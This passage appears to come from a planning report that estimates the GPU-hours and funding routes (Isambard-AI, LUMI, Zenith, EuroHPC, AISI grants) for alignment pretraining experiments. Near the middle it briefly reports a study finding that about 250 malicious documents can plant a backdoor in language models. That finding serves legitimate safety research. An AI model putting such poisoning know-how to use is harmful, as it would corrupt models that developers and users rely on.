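One GPU-hour on Isambard-AI should provide close to one reference H100-hour, because each GH200 contains an H100 GPU (University of Bristol, *Lifting the lid on Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer*). A complete run by Tice and colleagues took 20,000 GPU-hours to do about 16,200 reference H100-hours of arithmetic, a ratio of 0.8. The ratios for the two model sizes in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, also trained on GH200s, are 0.9 and 1.0.

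LUMI uses an older AMD chip, the MI250X, with a 16-bit peak of 383 teraFLOP/s. An hour on this chip equals 0.39 reference H100-hours at 40% MFU and 0.29 at 30%. Each MI250X has two halves that software treats as separate GPUs, but LUMI counts an hour on the pair as one GPU-hour. A team that counts the halves separately would request twice as many hours as it needs.

Zenith's MI355X is much faster. OLCF, an American supercomputing centre that is installing the same chip, gives the chip's speed as 5 petaFLOP/s for 8-bit training, which implies about 2,500 teraFLOP/s at 16 bits. New chips often run well below their peak speed (the Beam team reached an MFU of 21% on B300s), so the estimates below assume an MFU of 20% to 40%.

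| Machine and chip | Reference H100-hours per GPU-hour | GPU-hours for one SafeLM-sized run | GPU-hours for one 6.9-billion-parameter run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, GH200 | 0.8–1.0 | 4,300–5,400 | 20,000 (reported) |
| LUMI, MI250X | 0.29–0.39 | 11,100–14,800 | 41,800–55,800 |
| Zenith, MI355X | 1.3–2.5 | 1,700–3,400 | 6,400–12,800 |

A Gateway award provides the same number of hours on either UK machine, so it could allow up to three times as much training on Zenith as on Isambard-AI. Zenith's chips also have 288 gigabytes of memory each, compared with 96 on Isambard-AI. By the earlier estimates for *Deep Ignorance*, 288 gigabytes is enough to train a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 16 texts per chip without repeating the forward pass.

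### How porting uses up an award

Moving training code to a different kind of chip takes GPU time as well as staff time. According to the University of Cambridge's *Zenith Quick Start Guide*, code written in PyTorch for Nvidia chips generally runs unchanged on Zenith's AMD chips. But torchrun, a common tool for starting training jobs, works on only one Zenith server at a time because communication between servers fails. A 32-chip run needs four servers, so the team would have to start it another way. Routines written by hand for Nvidia chips, such as those in the NanoGPT speedrun, need an AMD version or a slower substitute.

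Isambard-AI has Arm processors, so some compiled software needs rebuilding there, as on DeltaAI.

Cambridge counts interactive sessions against a team's award, including sessions used to find bugs. Two people who each run an eight-GPU server for 40 hours a week would use 1,280 GPU-hours in two weeks, or 13% of a Gateway award. A team should therefore test its code on one or two GPUs before reserving whole servers. The three months begin as soon as UKRI makes the award, and the project can't postpone them, so a team should also finish preparing its data before it applies.

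Errors in porting the code to a new machine can also distort the comparison. If a team trains its baseline on one machine and the altered model on another, differences in software or numerical precision could affect the result. The team should train both models on the same machine with the same code, even if moving one would save hours.

### Which studies would fit

A Gateway award on Isambard-AI provides 10,000 GPU-hours, barely enough to train two SafeLM-sized models. At the training speed of the smaller *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* models, the pair would take about 9,400 GPU-hours, leaving little for testing. UKRI offers a single 50% top-up to projects that have used over 90% of their hours, which would bring the total to 15,000. The 580-hour comparison of late good-AI text with ordinary text, proposed earlier, would easily fit within the award.

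One 6.9-billion-parameter run is too large for a Gateway award on Isambard-AI, even with the top-up. It might fit on Zenith, but only if the code were ported successfully. The main comparison by Tice and colleagues took about 62,000 GPU-hours, so it needs one of the larger routes. The largest award in the open access call could have covered it more than 20 times over. A EuroHPC science award could also cover it, since the three complete runs would take about 125,000 to 167,000 GPU-hours on LUMI, within the 360,000-hour limit.

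A UK academic team that needs between 15,000 and 50,000 GPU-hours therefore has no suitable route, and one that needs more has to wait for the next large call. A Gateway project is still a useful first step, because the *AI open access call* judged applicants partly on their previous use of GPUs. In the Innovator route, UKRI held back part of a new user's award until they had shown that the project worked at scale, for example by using 10,000 GPU-hours (UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers*).

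EuroHPC's industrial modes are by far the fastest, while academics wait about as long as they might for NAIRR. The UK's large calls were processed quickly after they closed, but UKRI can pause a project for urgent national work, so teams on these awards should save checkpoints often enough to recover from an interruption.

The programmes' publication duties are harder to compare. The UK call pages don't list a requirement to publish results, though the award terms could add conditions. Cambridge asks users to acknowledge Zenith in papers and presentations. EuroHPC sets out its obligations in documents attached to each call. NAIRR requires open results, so a UK award may be easier for a team that needs to withhold a hazardous dataset, but the team would need to check the terms before accepting.

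### Alignment research on public machines

There is strong evidence that Geodesic Research used Isambard-AI for its 2026 models. Tice and colleagues thank the Bristol centre for access, and the University of Bristol lists the project among Isambard-AI's users. The team used 256 chips, about 5% of the machine. The last stage of post-training ran elsewhere because it used B200s, which Isambard-AI does not have.

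Other groups may find it hard to get computing time the way Geodesic Research did. Geodesic describes a "compute partnership" with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), so its hours may not have come through an open call. Geodesic also plans to acquire its own cluster, which suggests that this access doesn't meet all its needs.

AISI used Isambard-AI for another pretraining study, with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They tested how many malicious documents it takes to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. About 250 documents were enough across a wide range of model sizes.

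Outside both programmes, *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* trained its models on Alps, Switzerland's national supercomputer, through the Swiss AI Initiative. That study and the one by Tice and colleagues each took tens of thousands of GPU-hours, which is an ordinary amount for these machines. A project on British languages has used more than half a million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI. Competition is a larger obstacle than the size of the request, since every call for time on Isambard-AI has been oversubscribed.

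### Safety grants that include computing

AISI also funds outside researchers, and some of its grants come with computing time. Its largest programme is the Alignment Project, an international fund that awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round. AISI's *The Alignment Project* lists grants of £50,000 to £1 million, with cloud computing credits available on top.

The fund launched with up to £5 million in AWS credits. If 60 projects shared the full amount equally, each would get about £83,000. At $1.30 to the pound and the AWS prices quoted earlier, each share would buy 21,000 to 23,000 H100-hours, enough for one 6.9-billion-parameter run or about four SafeLM-sized ones. Actual shares probably varied widely, since many alignment projects need little computing.

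The first round drew more than 800 applications, according to AISI, so about one in 13 succeeded. Applications are now closed, and AISI said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

AISI's *Grants* describes a smaller scheme, the Challenge Fund, which offers £50,000 to £200,000 to universities and non-profits in any country. AISI decides case by case whether to add computing time. Spent entirely on rented chips, the maximum grant would buy 54,000 to 96,000 H100-hours at the rental prices assumed earlier, though most teams would also have salaries to pay. A decision takes roughly two to three months. AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, so a team renting GPUs would have to cover the first bills itself or ask for an advance.
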